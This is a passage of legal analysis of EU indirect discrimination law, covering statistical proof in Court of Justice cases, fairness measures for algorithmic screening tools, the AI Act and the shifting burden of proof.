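In *Cachaldora Fernández* (2015) the statistics covered the wrong group. Spanish law based invalidity pensions on contributions over a number of years and filled any gap with notional contributions, at a reduced rate if the worker's last job before the gap was part-time. The Spanish court pointed out that most part-timers were women. The Court of Justice answered that the rule harmed only those whose gap came directly after a part-time job. Somebody who had worked part-time for years and then briefly full-time before the gap was not affected. General statistics about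 part-time work therefore did not show that the rule harmed many more women than men.

The same difficulty arose in *Villar Láiz* (2019). The Spanish pension system based a part-timer's pension on her lower earnings and then reduced it again through a coefficient for part-time work. The referring court noted that 75% of part-timers were women. That percentage describes only the disadvantaged group, so the Court compared the shares of female and male employees who worked part-time, as in *Seymour-Smith*. These were 24.38% and 7.37%. The Spanish government said the disparity was smaller, with women accounting for about 60% of the pensions to which the part-time rule had been applied between 2014 and 2017.

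The Court did not choose between these sets of figures. It noted that the second reduction harmed only people who had worked less than two thirds of full-time hours, about 65% of part-timers, and told the Spanish court to make the comparison for that group. Unlike in *Cachaldora Fernández*, the imprecise figures did not defeat the claim. That group made up most of the part-time workforce, so the general figures were at least a reasonable indication. The Court also repeated that a claimant may prove disadvantage by any means.

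In *CJ v Tesorería General de la Seguridad Social* (2022), the result depended on the size of the pool. Spain excluded domestic workers from unemployment benefit. The Court counted all 15.9 million employees in the general social security scheme, because the exclusion helped to determine who in that scheme could receive the benefit. A pool of only domestic workers would have shown no difference between men and women, because the law excluded everyone in it. Domestic workers made up 4.72% of the women in the general scheme and 0.21% of the men. The Court considered the women's share significantly greater, provided that the Spanish court found the figures valid.

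Spain also argued that domestic workers were not in a comparable situation to other employees. The Court called the argument irrelevant because it is relevant only to direct discrimination. A claimant who expects a long dispute about comparators therefore has a reason to claim indirect discrimination. The respondent can still rely on real differences between jobs, but only as part of its justification, which it has to prove.

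A claimant often lacks figures for the right comparison pool. Under *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), she can rely on general labour market data if she cannot reasonably get more precise figures.

### Whether the favoured group must be mostly men

In *KfH*, an overtime rule disadvantaged mostly women, but the workers it favoured were also mostly women. A German home dialysis provider paid a 30% overtime supplement only for hours worked beyond a full-timer's normal 38.5 a week. One claimant, a care assistant contracted for 40% of those hours, would have had to work about 23 extra hours a week before earning any supplement.

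Women made up 77% of the provider's more than 5,000 employees, 85% of its part-timers and 68% of its full-timers. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether a claimant must show both that the disadvantaged group is mostly women and that the favoured group is mostly men. Such a requirement would make indirect discrimination nearly impossible to prove in nursing, childcare and other occupations where women are the majority in both groups.

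The Court of Justice held that she need not show this. Under the directive, the only question is whether a rule puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other. The comparison is between the share of women who work part-time and the share of men who do. About 35% of the men worked part-time. The Court described the women's share as apparently considerably higher, and it was about 58% according to the provider's figures. Ius Laboris' *Double discrimination against part-time workers* (2024) expects the ruling to cause difficulties in sectors with similar collective agreements and many part-time staff.

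The ruling also corrects a habit, dating from the early cases, of judging disadvantage by the share of women among the people harmed. The fact that 85% of part-timers are women proves little in a workforce that is 77% female. Conversely, in a mostly male workforce, women may be a minority of the people harmed and still suffer the greater disadvantage.

### Ethnic origin

Statistics on sex are widely available in the EU, but employers and banks seldom record ethnic origin. Ethnic groups are also harder to define. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked some foreign-born borrowers for extra proof of identity. Mr Huskic, who complained, had to provide it, but his Danish-born partner did not. One argument was that people of Danish ethnicity would always be treated better, whatever the other borrower's origin. The Court answered that the lender applied the demand to everyone born outside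 the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It required a "specific concrete comparison", not a general one, showing that a particular ethnic origin was put at a disadvantage.

The claim in *Maniero* (2018) failed for a similar reason. Mr Maniero, an Italian living in Germany with a law degree from a university in Armenia, wanted a German foundation's scholarship for legal studies abroad. The foundation considered only applicants who had passed the First State Examination, which German law students take at the end of their university course. The Court accepted that the directive covers such scholarships but found no indirect discrimination, because nothing showed that the requirement affected people of one ethnic origin more than people of another. Both those who had passed the examination and those who had not could include people of any origin. Evidence that few law graduates of a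 certain origin had passed it might have helped him.

The two cases left it unclear how an ethnically mixed group could succeed. *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (de Vries and Ganty, 2026) describes scholars' criticism of the apparent requirement that everyone affected share one ethnicity. *Slagelse*, the Danish housing case of 2025, removed that requirement, but a claimant must still show that the rule affects the ethnic groups she relies on more than it affects others. A borrower in Mr Huskic's position would therefore need evidence about the ethnic origins of the customers subject to the lender's demand, not only a list of their birthplaces.

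De Vries and Ganty think the Court confused matters by examining indirect discrimination in *Slagelse* at all. If the Danish judges decide that the category of non-Western residents has nothing to do with ethnic origin, it is hard to say which ethnic groups the law could disadvantage. But they think this part of the ruling would be useful if parliament dropped the category and selected neighbourhoods by income and employment alone. Tenants could then calculate what share of each ethnic group in public housing lives in the selected areas, and compare it with the share for everyone else.

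The European Court of Human Rights had considered such a calculation in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava complained that the authorities had placed them in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. Their lawyers collected figures from the city's schools. Roma made up 2.26% of the pupils in ordinary primary schools and 56% of those in special schools. Among Roma pupils, 50.3% attended a special school, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, so a Roma child was about 28 times as likely to be in one.

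The government objected that head teachers had supplied the ethnic data and that there were no official figures. The judges accepted that the numbers might not be entirely reliable, but national data and reports by international bodies showed the same pattern, so the exact percentage did not matter. They held that reliable and significant statistics, or other evidence, can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. The government also relied on psychological tests of each child, but the judges answered that tests designed for the majority population might produce biased results.

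They also declined to examine the eighteen placements one by one. They reasoned that because the system disadvantaged Roma children as a group, the applicants, as members of that group, had necessarily suffered the same discrimination. This reasoning could help someone rejected by a biased scoring tool, because she may be unable to show that an unbiased tool would have accepted her. But it is weaker when the gap between groups is smaller. It is much easier to infer that each member of a group suffered discrimination when half of the group is in special schools than when a tool rejects 70% of women and 60% of men.

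### A screening tool that passes 400 men and 300 women

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company. A screening tool sends 400 of the men and 300 of the women to a recruiter and rejects the rest. This result can be presented in four ways.

| Measure | Men | Women | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 30% | Women pass at 75% of the men's rate |
| Failure rate | 60% | 70% | Women fail at 117% of the men's rate |
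| Share of the 700 who passed | 57% | 43% | 14 percentage points |
| Share of the 1,300 rejected | 46% | 54% | 8 percentage points |

The claimant will cite the first row, which means that a woman's chance of reaching a recruiter is a quarter lower than a man's. The company will prefer the second or fourth row, and may add that women make up 54% of rejected applicants, below even the 60% that Advocate General Léger thought too low.

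The make-up of the rejected group is the weakest of these measures because it changes with the number of women and men who apply. If only 250 women had applied and the tool had passed 30% of them, it would have rejected 175 women and 600 men. Women would then be 23% of those rejected, although each woman's chance of passing would be the same as before. Pass and failure rates do not depend on these numbers, which is why the Court compares proportions within each sex.

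Pass rates and failure rates can give opposite impressions of the same tool. The gap in percentage points is the same on either measure, but the ratio between men's and women's rates depends on how selective the tool is. A lenient tool that passes 99% of men and 98% of women has almost equal pass rates, yet it fails women twice as often. A strict tool that passes 2% of men and 1% of women has almost equal failure rates, yet women are half as likely as men to pass.

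It is therefore uncertain whether the gap in the example is larger than the one the Court doubted in *Seymour-Smith*. The gap in pass rates is clearly larger, since women pass at 75% of the men's rate rather than 89%, but the gap in failure rates is smaller, since women fail at 1.17 times the men's rate rather than 1.38 times. The pass rate is the more natural measure, because the Court looked at the people who met the condition and the applicants here are competing for a place among the 700. On that basis, the women have a stronger case than Ms Seymour-Smith had on the 1985 figures.

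The company may also try to change the pool. Suppose that nobody without an engineering degree passes, and that 500 of the men and 350 of the women have one. Among applicants with the degree, the tool passes 80% of the men and 86% of the women, so the gap is reversed. Which calculation is right depends on what the claimant challenges. If she challenges the degree requirement, the pool should include everyone subject to it, because leaving out those who fail it would hide its effect. If she accepts the requirement and challenges only the score that the tool gives to engineers, the smaller pool is appropriate, and these figures show no disadvantage to women.

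A gap in pass rates can also arise by chance. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, an unbiased tool would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more in either direction only about three times in a million. With 100 of each, where a ten-point gap could mean that 40 men and 30 women passed, it would do so roughly one time in seven. A claimant against a small employer may therefore need figures for several years, or results from other customers of the same software.

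### Whether a fixed threshold would be better

EU law sets no numerical threshold for how large a disparity must be. The only guides are the phrases "considerably smaller" and "significantly greater", which the national court applies. Since 1978, American enforcement agencies have used a rule of thumb that generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The screening tool, at 75%, would fail that test. The Court's cases do not fit any such number, as the following figures show. The figures are calculated from the numbers before the courts, and the percentages are the shares of each group that the disputed rule harmed.

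| Case | Men, or non-Roma | Women, or Roma | Difference in points | Ratio of shares harmed | Ratio of shares not harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seymour-Smith*, 1985 figures | 22.6% | 31.1% | 8.5 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| *Villar Láiz*, all part-timers | 7.4% | 24.4% | 17.0 | 3.3 | 0.82 |
| *CJ v Tesorería General* | 0.2% | 4.7% | 4.5 | 22 | 0.95 |
| *KfH* | 35% | 58% | 23 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| *D.H.* | 1.8% | 50.3% | 48.5 | 28 | 0.51 |

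The domestic workers won on a difference of 4.5 points, about half the gap that the Court had doubted was large enough in 1999. Their case would have failed the American four-fifths test if the test were applied to the people a rule leaves unharmed, and Ms Villar Láiz's would have narrowly failed it too. A threshold for the ratio of shares harmed would fit the European cases better, but it would have to lie between 1.4 and 1.7. The screening tool's ratio of 1.17 would fall well below that threshold, even though a woman's chance of success is a quarter lower than a man's.

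The main argument for a threshold is predictability. In the British litigation, judges who agreed on every figure disagreed on whether the gap was considerable, and claimants cannot sensibly budget for a lawsuit with that much uncertainty. Companies testing software before they use it also need to know which results indicate a legal risk. Courts in 27 member states now apply the same vague wording to similar figures, so a tool that is acceptable in one country may be suspect in another.

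However, a single numerical threshold would first require choosing a measure of disparity, and that choice would decide many cases. A threshold would also encourage designers to tune a system until it just complies, although a tool that passes women at 81% of the men's rate is hardly better for them than one that does so at 79%. It would also be hard to reconcile with the wording of the directives, which allows evidence of likely effects where there are no outcomes to measure, and with the rule in *Seymour-Smith* that a smaller gap may count if it lasts.

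Statistical significance, which the Commission suggested in 1999, is no substitute, because it depends mostly on how much data the claimant has. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, pass rates of 40% and 39.5% would be significantly different by the usual standard, but with 100 of each, rates of 40% and 30% would not. Significance can show that a gap is real, but a court must still decide whether the gap is large enough.

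A numerical threshold makes more sense as a warning than as a legal rule. A company could reasonably investigate every tool whose pass rates for two groups differ by more than a tenth. If a court treated smaller gaps as automatically lawful, the company would have no reason to look at them, even if they recurred every month.

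## Statistical fairness measures compared with the legal test

Developers who check a model for bias usually calculate fairness measures, which compare the model's results for different groups. In a lawsuit over a screening tool, the employer may present a good result on one measure and the claimant a bad result on another. The judge then has to decide which measure, if any, matches the comparison the law requires.

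### What the measures compare

Most measures belong to one of three families. In the formulas below, A is the protected ground, and a and b are two groups, such as women and men. Ŷ is the system's decision, and Ŷ = 1 means the applicant passes. Y is the fact the system tries to predict, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well. S is the system's score, from 0 to 1. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that passes.

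Demographic parity requires the same pass rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require the same pass rate among suitable applicants of every group, and the same pass rate among unsuitable ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. Of the women who score 0.7, 70% should be suitable, and so should 70% of the men:

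P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s

Predictive parity is the counterpart of calibration for a tool that only passes or rejects people. It requires that, among those who pass, the share who are suitable is the same in each group.

### Why they conflict

Suppose the screening tool that passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women is used on a group in which 400 of the men and 200 of the women would do the job well. Suppose also that it passes 70% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It then passes 280 suitable and 120 unsuitable men, and 140 suitable and 160 unsuitable women. The error rates are the same for both sexes, but 40% of men pass and only 30% of women. Predictive parity fails too, because 70% of the men who pass are suitable, compared with 47% of the women who pass.

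The company cannot achieve demographic parity or predictive parity without making its error rates unequal. For demographic parity, it would have to pass 400 women. Only 200 are suitable, so at least 200 unsuitable women would pass, which is 25% of the unsuitable women compared with 20% of the unsuitable men. For predictive parity, it could keep the 140 suitable women it already passes and pass only 60 unsuitable ones. The company would therefore pass 400 women under demographic parity, 300 under equal error rates and 200 under predictive parity.

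The measures conflict because the share of suitable people, known as the base rate, differs between the groups. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that no model can then satisfy all these measures at once. A model that never made a mistake would satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity, but it would still fail demographic parity because it would pass 400 men and 200 women.

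A dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, made the conflict famous. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) recounts that ProPublica journalists found unequal error rates: among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

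### Which measure resembles the Court's comparison

Demographic parity is the statistical measure closest to the legal test. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court of Justice compared the shares of men and women who could meet a condition. These shares are pass rates, which can be calculated without knowing who was suitable. But the Court looks for a considerable gap, whereas pass rates of 40% and 39.5% already violate parity. A company with equal pass rates may also still have discriminated, for instance if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. Grazioso and colleagues write that parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination.

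Equal error rates are harder to use in court because measuring them requires knowing which people the system wrongly rejected. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it is unlikely to lend to them just to find out. The measure works better for identity checks, where the company can quickly establish whether a rejected courier was who he said he was. Almost everyone who logs in is genuine, so the rate of wrongful rejections is nearly the same as the overall rejection rate.

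Calibration concerns how far to trust a score, and a calibrated score can still leave one group with far fewer jobs or loans. Calibration is therefore more useful to a respondent who wants to justify a disadvantage by the accuracy of its predictions than to a claimant who has to show the disadvantage.

Audits based on demographic parity often borrow the American four-fifths rule, which appeals to programmers because software can check a numerical threshold. EU law has no such threshold, so an audit showing that a tool's ratio is above 0.8 gives an employer in the EU no legal protection.

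### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed a measure meant to fit European case law. They first criticised the practice of asking mainly whether women were a large majority of the people harmed, a test they call negative dominance. *KfH* later corrected this practice. The test works tolerably when the groups are of equal size but fails to protect minorities. In their example, a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 Black employees. If the rule also harms 10 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed. A company could also split the women it had harmed into Black, white and Asian women and show that none of these groups was a majority.

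Their own measure uses two shares. D is the protected group's share among the people rejected, and A now stands for its share among the people accepted. If D is larger than A, the group is over-represented among the rejected. For the conditional version, an auditor divides everyone into subgroups by a variable that might explain the gap, such as the job applied for, and averages the differences by subgroup size:

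CDD = (n₁ ÷ n) × (D₁ − A₁) + (n₂ ÷ n) × (D₂ − A₂) + …

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first subgroup, D₁ and A₁ are the shares within it, and n is the total.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the calculation on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, a difference of 14 percentage points against them. Because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, the difference reversed when the figures were averaged by department, with women making up 40% of rejected applicants and 42% of admitted ones.

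The same can happen to the screening tool. Suppose that its 2,000 applicants wanted two different jobs.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women among rejected (D) | Women among accepted (A) | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 360 of 800 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Job B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Both jobs | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 54% | 43% | 11 points |

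The disparity is 11 points when all applicants are counted together. When they are split by job, it is zero for each job, so the average is also zero. The whole gap arises because 60% of the women but only 20% of the men applied for job B, where the tool passes fewer people.

### Whether the job is a fair variable to split by

The zero means only that the job accounts for the gap statistically. Whether that explanation is legally acceptable depends on what the claimant challenges and on why the pass rates for the two jobs differ.

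If she challenges only the score used for job B, these figures show no disadvantage. But suppose the company set a higher cut-off for job B than for job A, although both jobs have the same number of vacancies and need the same skills. The higher cut-off is then a criterion that mostly affects women, who are 600 of the 800 people who face it. The judge must look at both jobs together to see its effect, because splitting the figures by job would remove the difference she complains about. *Enderby* (1993) gives her some support. In that case British speech therapists, almost all of them women, earned less than pharmacists, who were more often men. Comparing therapists only with each other would not have shown this difference. The Court held that the employer had to justify it if the two jobs were of equal value and the statistics were sound.

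In the extreme case, a respondent divides people into subgroups by the disputed rule itself. The haulage firm's rule excludes 45 of 100 women and 15 of 100 men. It rejects everybody with a long gap in their work history and nobody without one, so men and women within each subgroup have the same outcomes. Any neutral rule passes this test, however much it harms a group, and splitting by a close proxy for the rule has nearly the same effect. Grazioso and colleagues warn that splitting by a proxy can mask a disparity. They compare choosing the variable to objective justification, because in both cases somebody must decide which reasons for a difference are legitimate.

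It also matters when the company splits its figures. If it may do so before a presumption arises, the claimant may lose without the company ever explaining why job B is more selective. If the split belongs to justification, the company has to prove that there is a good reason. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, place the split at the justification stage. They argue that once a court has accepted a justification, the system as a whole should satisfy conditional parity for the accepted variable. This fits *CJ v Tesorería General*, in which the Court treated comparability as irrelevant to indirect discrimination.

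The average can also conceal gaps that point in opposite directions. One Berkeley department admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants, while most of the others admitted men and women at similar rates. Wachter and colleagues attribute such swings to chance, but a gap of that size would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A man rejected by that department would have a stronger case than the overall gap of two points suggests.

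The measure also understates harm to small minorities, a flaw its inventors criticised in the Court's older test. If a tool passes 392 of 980 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants, the pass rates are 40% and 20%, a worse ratio for the minority than for women in the screening example. Yet the minority makes up 2.6% of rejected applicants and 1.0% of accepted ones, so the disparity is only 1.6 points. A claimant from a small group should therefore present pass rates as well.

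Finally, an auditor who tries enough variables will find some subgroup with a gap by chance, and a developer may use the same kind of search to find a variable that makes a gap disappear. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a single subgroup only where there was already a reason to suspect a gap. They also want companies to publish the variables they chose, so that others can dispute the choice.

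### Measures that preserve existing inequality

The example of suitable applicants assumed that somebody knew who would do the job well. Often, though, a model learns from past decisions, which are then treated as the correct answers. Suppose Y records whom recruiters invited in the past, and they invited 40% of men and 20% of women. A tool that copied those decisions exactly would make no errors when measured against Y, so it would satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity while passing men at twice the rate of women.

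*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* defines a measure as bias preserving if a model that reproduces its training data perfectly always satisfies it. Measures that such a model can fail, including demographic parity and conditional demographic parity, are bias transforming, because using them requires people to decide which differences are acceptable. The paper classifies 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 survey as bias preserving, two of them only if the model can predict perfectly without using the protected ground.

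The paper's main example is the algorithm that replaced school-leaving exams in England in 2020. It matched pupils' grades to their schools' past results, so strong pupils at weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. The algorithm worked as designed when judged by how well it reproduced earlier results.

Wachter and colleagues argue that if a company uses a bias-preserving measure to shape decisions in a field with known inequality, such as recruitment, an accurate model will repeat the old disadvantage. Evidence of past inequality would therefore already go far towards establishing a prima facie case. They also argue that the company would struggle to show that its approach was necessary, because a bias-transforming measure might have achieved its aim with less harm. They consider both kinds of measure acceptable when used only for diagnosis.

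The first conclusion is probably too strong. The legal test concerns the effect of the tool in dispute, and a judge will want figures on whom it rejected, whichever measure its developers used. A claimant could support the second by showing that an alternative model predicts performance equally well and rejects fewer women. This is an ordinary argument about necessity and does not depend on the label.

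In her opinion in *YS v NK* (2020), which Weerts and colleagues discuss, Advocate General Kokott considered an Austrian law that cut large company pensions and so affected mostly men. She thought that any such effect reflected men's existing economic advantage, and that the requirements for justifying it were lower because the law did not worsen inequality between the sexes. On that reasoning, an automated tool that prolongs women's existing disadvantage should need a stronger justification than one that happens to disadvantage men.

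Bias-transforming measures can also do harm. If a bank lends at equal rates to groups with unequal incomes, some borrowers will be unable to repay, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. An employer can also reach parity by passing 300 men instead of 400, without helping any woman. In *Cresco* (2019), Austrian law gave a paid public holiday only to members of certain churches, and the Court required employers to extend it to other workers until the legislature had restored equal treatment. Lowering the cut-off only for women raises a different problem because it uses sex as an input. In *Kalanke* (1995) and *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted preferences for women in recruitment and promotion only if they were not automatic, and software normally applies a cut-off automatically.

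### "Not a decision tree"

In a paper subtitled *Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, Weerts and colleagues write that a developer who asks what value a fairness measure must have for a system to be lawful will usually hear that it depends. They explain that every measure relies on an assumption about which differences between people may justify different results, and that the formula cannot show whether the assumption is right. Demographic parity treats no difference as a justification, while equal error rates treat differences in the recorded truth as an acceptable one. The Court decides which differences count case by case, sometimes inconsistently and rarely with statistics, so they conclude that no single measure or threshold can express legal compliance.

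Wachter and colleagues agree with much of this. They call the European approach "contextual equality" and argue that nobody should automate it, because only courts and legislators have the democratic legitimacy to decide who is comparable and how much disparity is too much. They propose conditional demographic disparity as a measure with no pass/fail threshold, which judges can weigh with other evidence.

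They still want a standard measure because judges' intuition fails with algorithms. A judge knows that part-time workers are mostly women, but does not know which groups share particular browsing habits. Without an agreed minimum of statistics, a company can choose the measure that makes its system look fairest, and a claimant who lacks the data can hardly object. They accept that the companies that hold the data may gain influence over questions that judges used to decide.

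The two positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. The remaining dispute is whether a standard figure would stay one piece of evidence or gradually become the test itself, as the four-fifths rule did to some extent among programmers. The danger is greatest if a company reports only the conditional figure, because the zero in the screening example hides both the original gap and the choice that removed it. If the company reports the pass rates before and after the split, and the reason for the split, the judge can decide whether to accept it.

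Experiments have not produced a measure that settles whether a result is fair in law. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models under a demographic parity constraint on three standard datasets, about reoffending, income and law students, and evaluated them with conditional demographic disparity. The constraint performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and on the justification offered.

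### Fairness measures under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment and credit-scoring tools, to examine their data for possible biases and take measures against them. It does not specify how to measure bias. Grazioso and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring.

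Researchers disagree about how far fairness measures will help providers comply with the AI Act. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) expects criteria based on these measures to help providers evaluate the risk of discrimination and choose ways to reduce it. *It's complicated* (2025) is more cautious, because the relevant duties in Article 10 concern a system's input data, while the usual measures describe its decisions. A tool could reject far more women than men even if its data were balanced, or reject both at similar rates even if they were not. The same paper notes that the act also requires technical documentation to state the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Output measures clearly belong in that documentation, so a claimant who obtained it could learn which ones the provider calculated.

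Good results on statistical fairness measures would not bind a court. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of monitoring in automated hiring, explains that a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair by a given measure, and may accept a disadvantage that the measure flags if the employer justifies it. The study recommends using the measures to identify risks.

An audit must describe the decision that people received. Grazioso and colleagues criticise the habit of reducing every decision to two outcomes and every ground to two groups. Suppose a tool invites 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women to interview, puts 300 men and 100 women on a reserve list, and rejects the rest. An audit that compares invitations with all other outcomes would show parity, although the tool rejected 500 women and 300 men.

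An audit that checks sex and ethnicity separately can miss a disparity between combinations of the two. If a tool passes 50% of white women and Black men but 30% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large, the pass rate is 40% for each sex and for each ethnic group. Only an audit of the four groups reveals the gap. One remedy is to treat each combination as its own group, but the number of groups then grows quickly with each added ground, and many become too small for reliable rates.

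## When the burden of proof moves to the respondent

In an ordinary civil case, the person who sues must prove every fact the claim depends on, and loses if the judge is undecided. In a discrimination case, the respondent knows why it acted and the claimant usually does not. Under EU law, therefore, once the claimant has proved facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none.

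### The rule and its exceptions

Article 8 of Directive 2000/43 applies when people who consider themselves wronged establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that direct or indirect discrimination has occurred. The respondent must then prove that it has not breached the principle of equal treatment. Article 10 of Directive 2000/78, Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 and Article 9 of Directive 2004/113 contain the same rule.

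If a rejected applicant says that a manager remarked, "We have enough women here," she must prove at the first stage that he said it, perhaps through a witness. She does not have to prove that her sex was the reason he rejected her. At the second stage, the employer must prove that her sex played no part in the decision. If the judge finds both accounts equally credible at this second stage, the employer loses.

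The American rule is weaker, as Lousada Arochena points out in a training paper for judges. A prima facie case in the United States only obliges the employer to offer a reason, and the employee must still prove discrimination. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an employee can lose even if the court disbelieves the employer's reason. Under the directives, an employer whose explanation the court disbelieves has not met its burden.

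The burden of proof does not shift in criminal proceedings, where the accused is presumed innocent. France and Belgium punish some discrimination as a crime, so a victim who relies on a criminal prosecution there does not benefit from the shift. Malta's equality body made the same distinction between civil and criminal cases when it defended the rule against criticism in *Why the shift in the burden of proof is essential to equality law* (2026).

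Member states may also leave the rule out of proceedings in which the court or authority must investigate the facts itself, because the claimant does not have to prove them. They may adopt rules more favourable to claimants, and the Pay Transparency Directive requires one. An employer that has not met its duties to provide information about pay must disprove pay discrimination even if the worker has not proved any facts that suggest it, unless the breach was minor and plainly unintentional.

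Respondents cannot avoid the second stage by paying. In *Braathens* (2021), a Swedish airline offered a passenger of Chilean origin the compensation he claimed for an extra security check, but denied discrimination. Swedish procedure then prevented the courts from examining whether discrimination had occurred. The Court of Justice held that Directive 2000/43 does not allow this, because money alone does not protect a claimant who wants a ruling on that question (De Rey and Foubert, *Civil Enforcement of Anti-Discrimination Legislation*, 2025).

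### From *Enderby* to legislation

The Court of Justice first shifted the burden in equal pay cases such as *Danfoss* (1989), where nobody outside the company could tell how it set pay. *Enderby* (1993) extended the shift to pay rates that anyone could look up. Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in the British National Health Service, sued in 1986. She earned £10,106 a year, while a clinical psychologist at an equivalent level earned £12,527 and a pharmacist £14,106, about 40% more than she did. The tribunals dismissed her claim. Each profession negotiated its pay separately, and none of the negotiations showed any sign of sex discrimination.

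The Court acknowledged that, unlike in earlier cases, the employer had no particular rule, such as one about part-time hours, that disadvantaged women, and its pay system was not opaque. But it held that the figures alone created a prima facie case if one job was almost exclusively female, the other was mostly male and the difference in pay was significant. The figures had to cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term effect. Dr Enderby could prove that a female profession earned less, but she could not prove why. The Court shifted the burden because workers would otherwise be unable to enforce equal pay in court.

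The Court also assumed that the jobs were of equal value, because the parties had agreed to argue about justification first. Other claimants have to prove equal value, as the Court made clear in *Brunnhofer*, and doing so can be the most expensive part of the case.

*Council Directive 97/80/EC* (1997) turned the case law into legislation for sex discrimination because, according to its preamble, some member states had not adapted their rules of proof satisfactorily. The directive did not at first bind the United Kingdom, where *Enderby* had begun, because it was based on an agreement on social policy that the British government had stayed out of. An amendment extended it to the United Kingdom in 1998. The directives of 2000 applied the same wording to the other protected grounds, and Directive 2006/54 later replaced the 1997 text.

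*The burden of proof in EU anti-discrimination law* (2026), in the *International Journal of Discrimination and the Law*, begins by noting that equal treatment would be "largely illusory" if victims had to prove everything. Although the burden can shift to the respondent, De Rey and Foubert write that very few cases reach a court and even fewer succeed. Ringelheim (2019), in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*, attributes the difficulty in most countries less to the legislation than to judges who misunderstand it.

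### How strong the first facts must be

The words "may be presumed" set no threshold for how likely discrimination must look before the burden moves. Neža Kogovšek Šalamon's slides for a judicial training course, *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law* (2026), note that no ruling has settled this. The best guidance is Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *Belov* (2012), an earlier case about Bulgarian electricity meters. She argued that demanding a high degree of certainty would make the shift practically redundant. But she also wrote that the rules must strike a fair balance between the parties and only modify the claimant's burden. Esperança Mealha's training slides of March 2026 cite this passage.

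National tests for shifting the burden differ widely. The Irish Labour Court has held that discrimination need not be the most likely explanation of the proven facts, as long as a court can reasonably infer it from them. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, as reproduced in LawEuro's *Shifting the burden of proof* (2019), is much stricter and requires the claimant to show that the protected characteristic is "the only reasonable explanation".

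Suppose the facts suggest a 40% probability that an applicant was rejected because of his age, and a 60% probability that the cause was a weak reference or chance. The burden would move in Ireland, but not under the *Handbook*'s formula or in a court that requires discrimination to be more likely than not. The Irish version fits the directives better, because a claimant who could exclude every other reasonable explanation would hardly need the burden to move.

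Courts mostly agree that belonging to a protected group and being treated badly is not enough to move the burden. Everybody has a sex, an age and an ethnic origin, so any rejected applicant could otherwise make the employer prove that it did not discriminate. Belgium's Constitutional Court requires facts that seem to point to an unlawful motive, and Irish courts require evidence of a connection with the protected ground. Hungary's statute appears to require only the characteristic and the disadvantage, but its Supreme Court has also required proof of a link between them. Ringelheim reports an exception in Ireland, where dismissing a pregnant woman is enough to move the burden.

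### Facts that have counted

The most common evidence of a link between the treatment and a protected characteristic is a comparator who fared better, but courts have accepted many other facts. One is a departure from the respondent's usual practice. An Irish tribunal inferred discrimination when a financial institution refused a loan to a Nigerian citizen who met its criteria. Timing can also count. A tribunal in Leuven, Belgium, presumed discrimination by association when a fitness centre dismissed its manager the day after he told his employer and colleagues that his newborn child was disabled.

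Failing to follow a required procedure can have the same effect. In *Otero Ramos* (2017), a nurse in a Spanish emergency ward asked for an assessment of the risks her work posed while she was breastfeeding. The Court of Justice held that if she showed the hospital had not examined her individual situation, the hospital had to prove that it had not discriminated.

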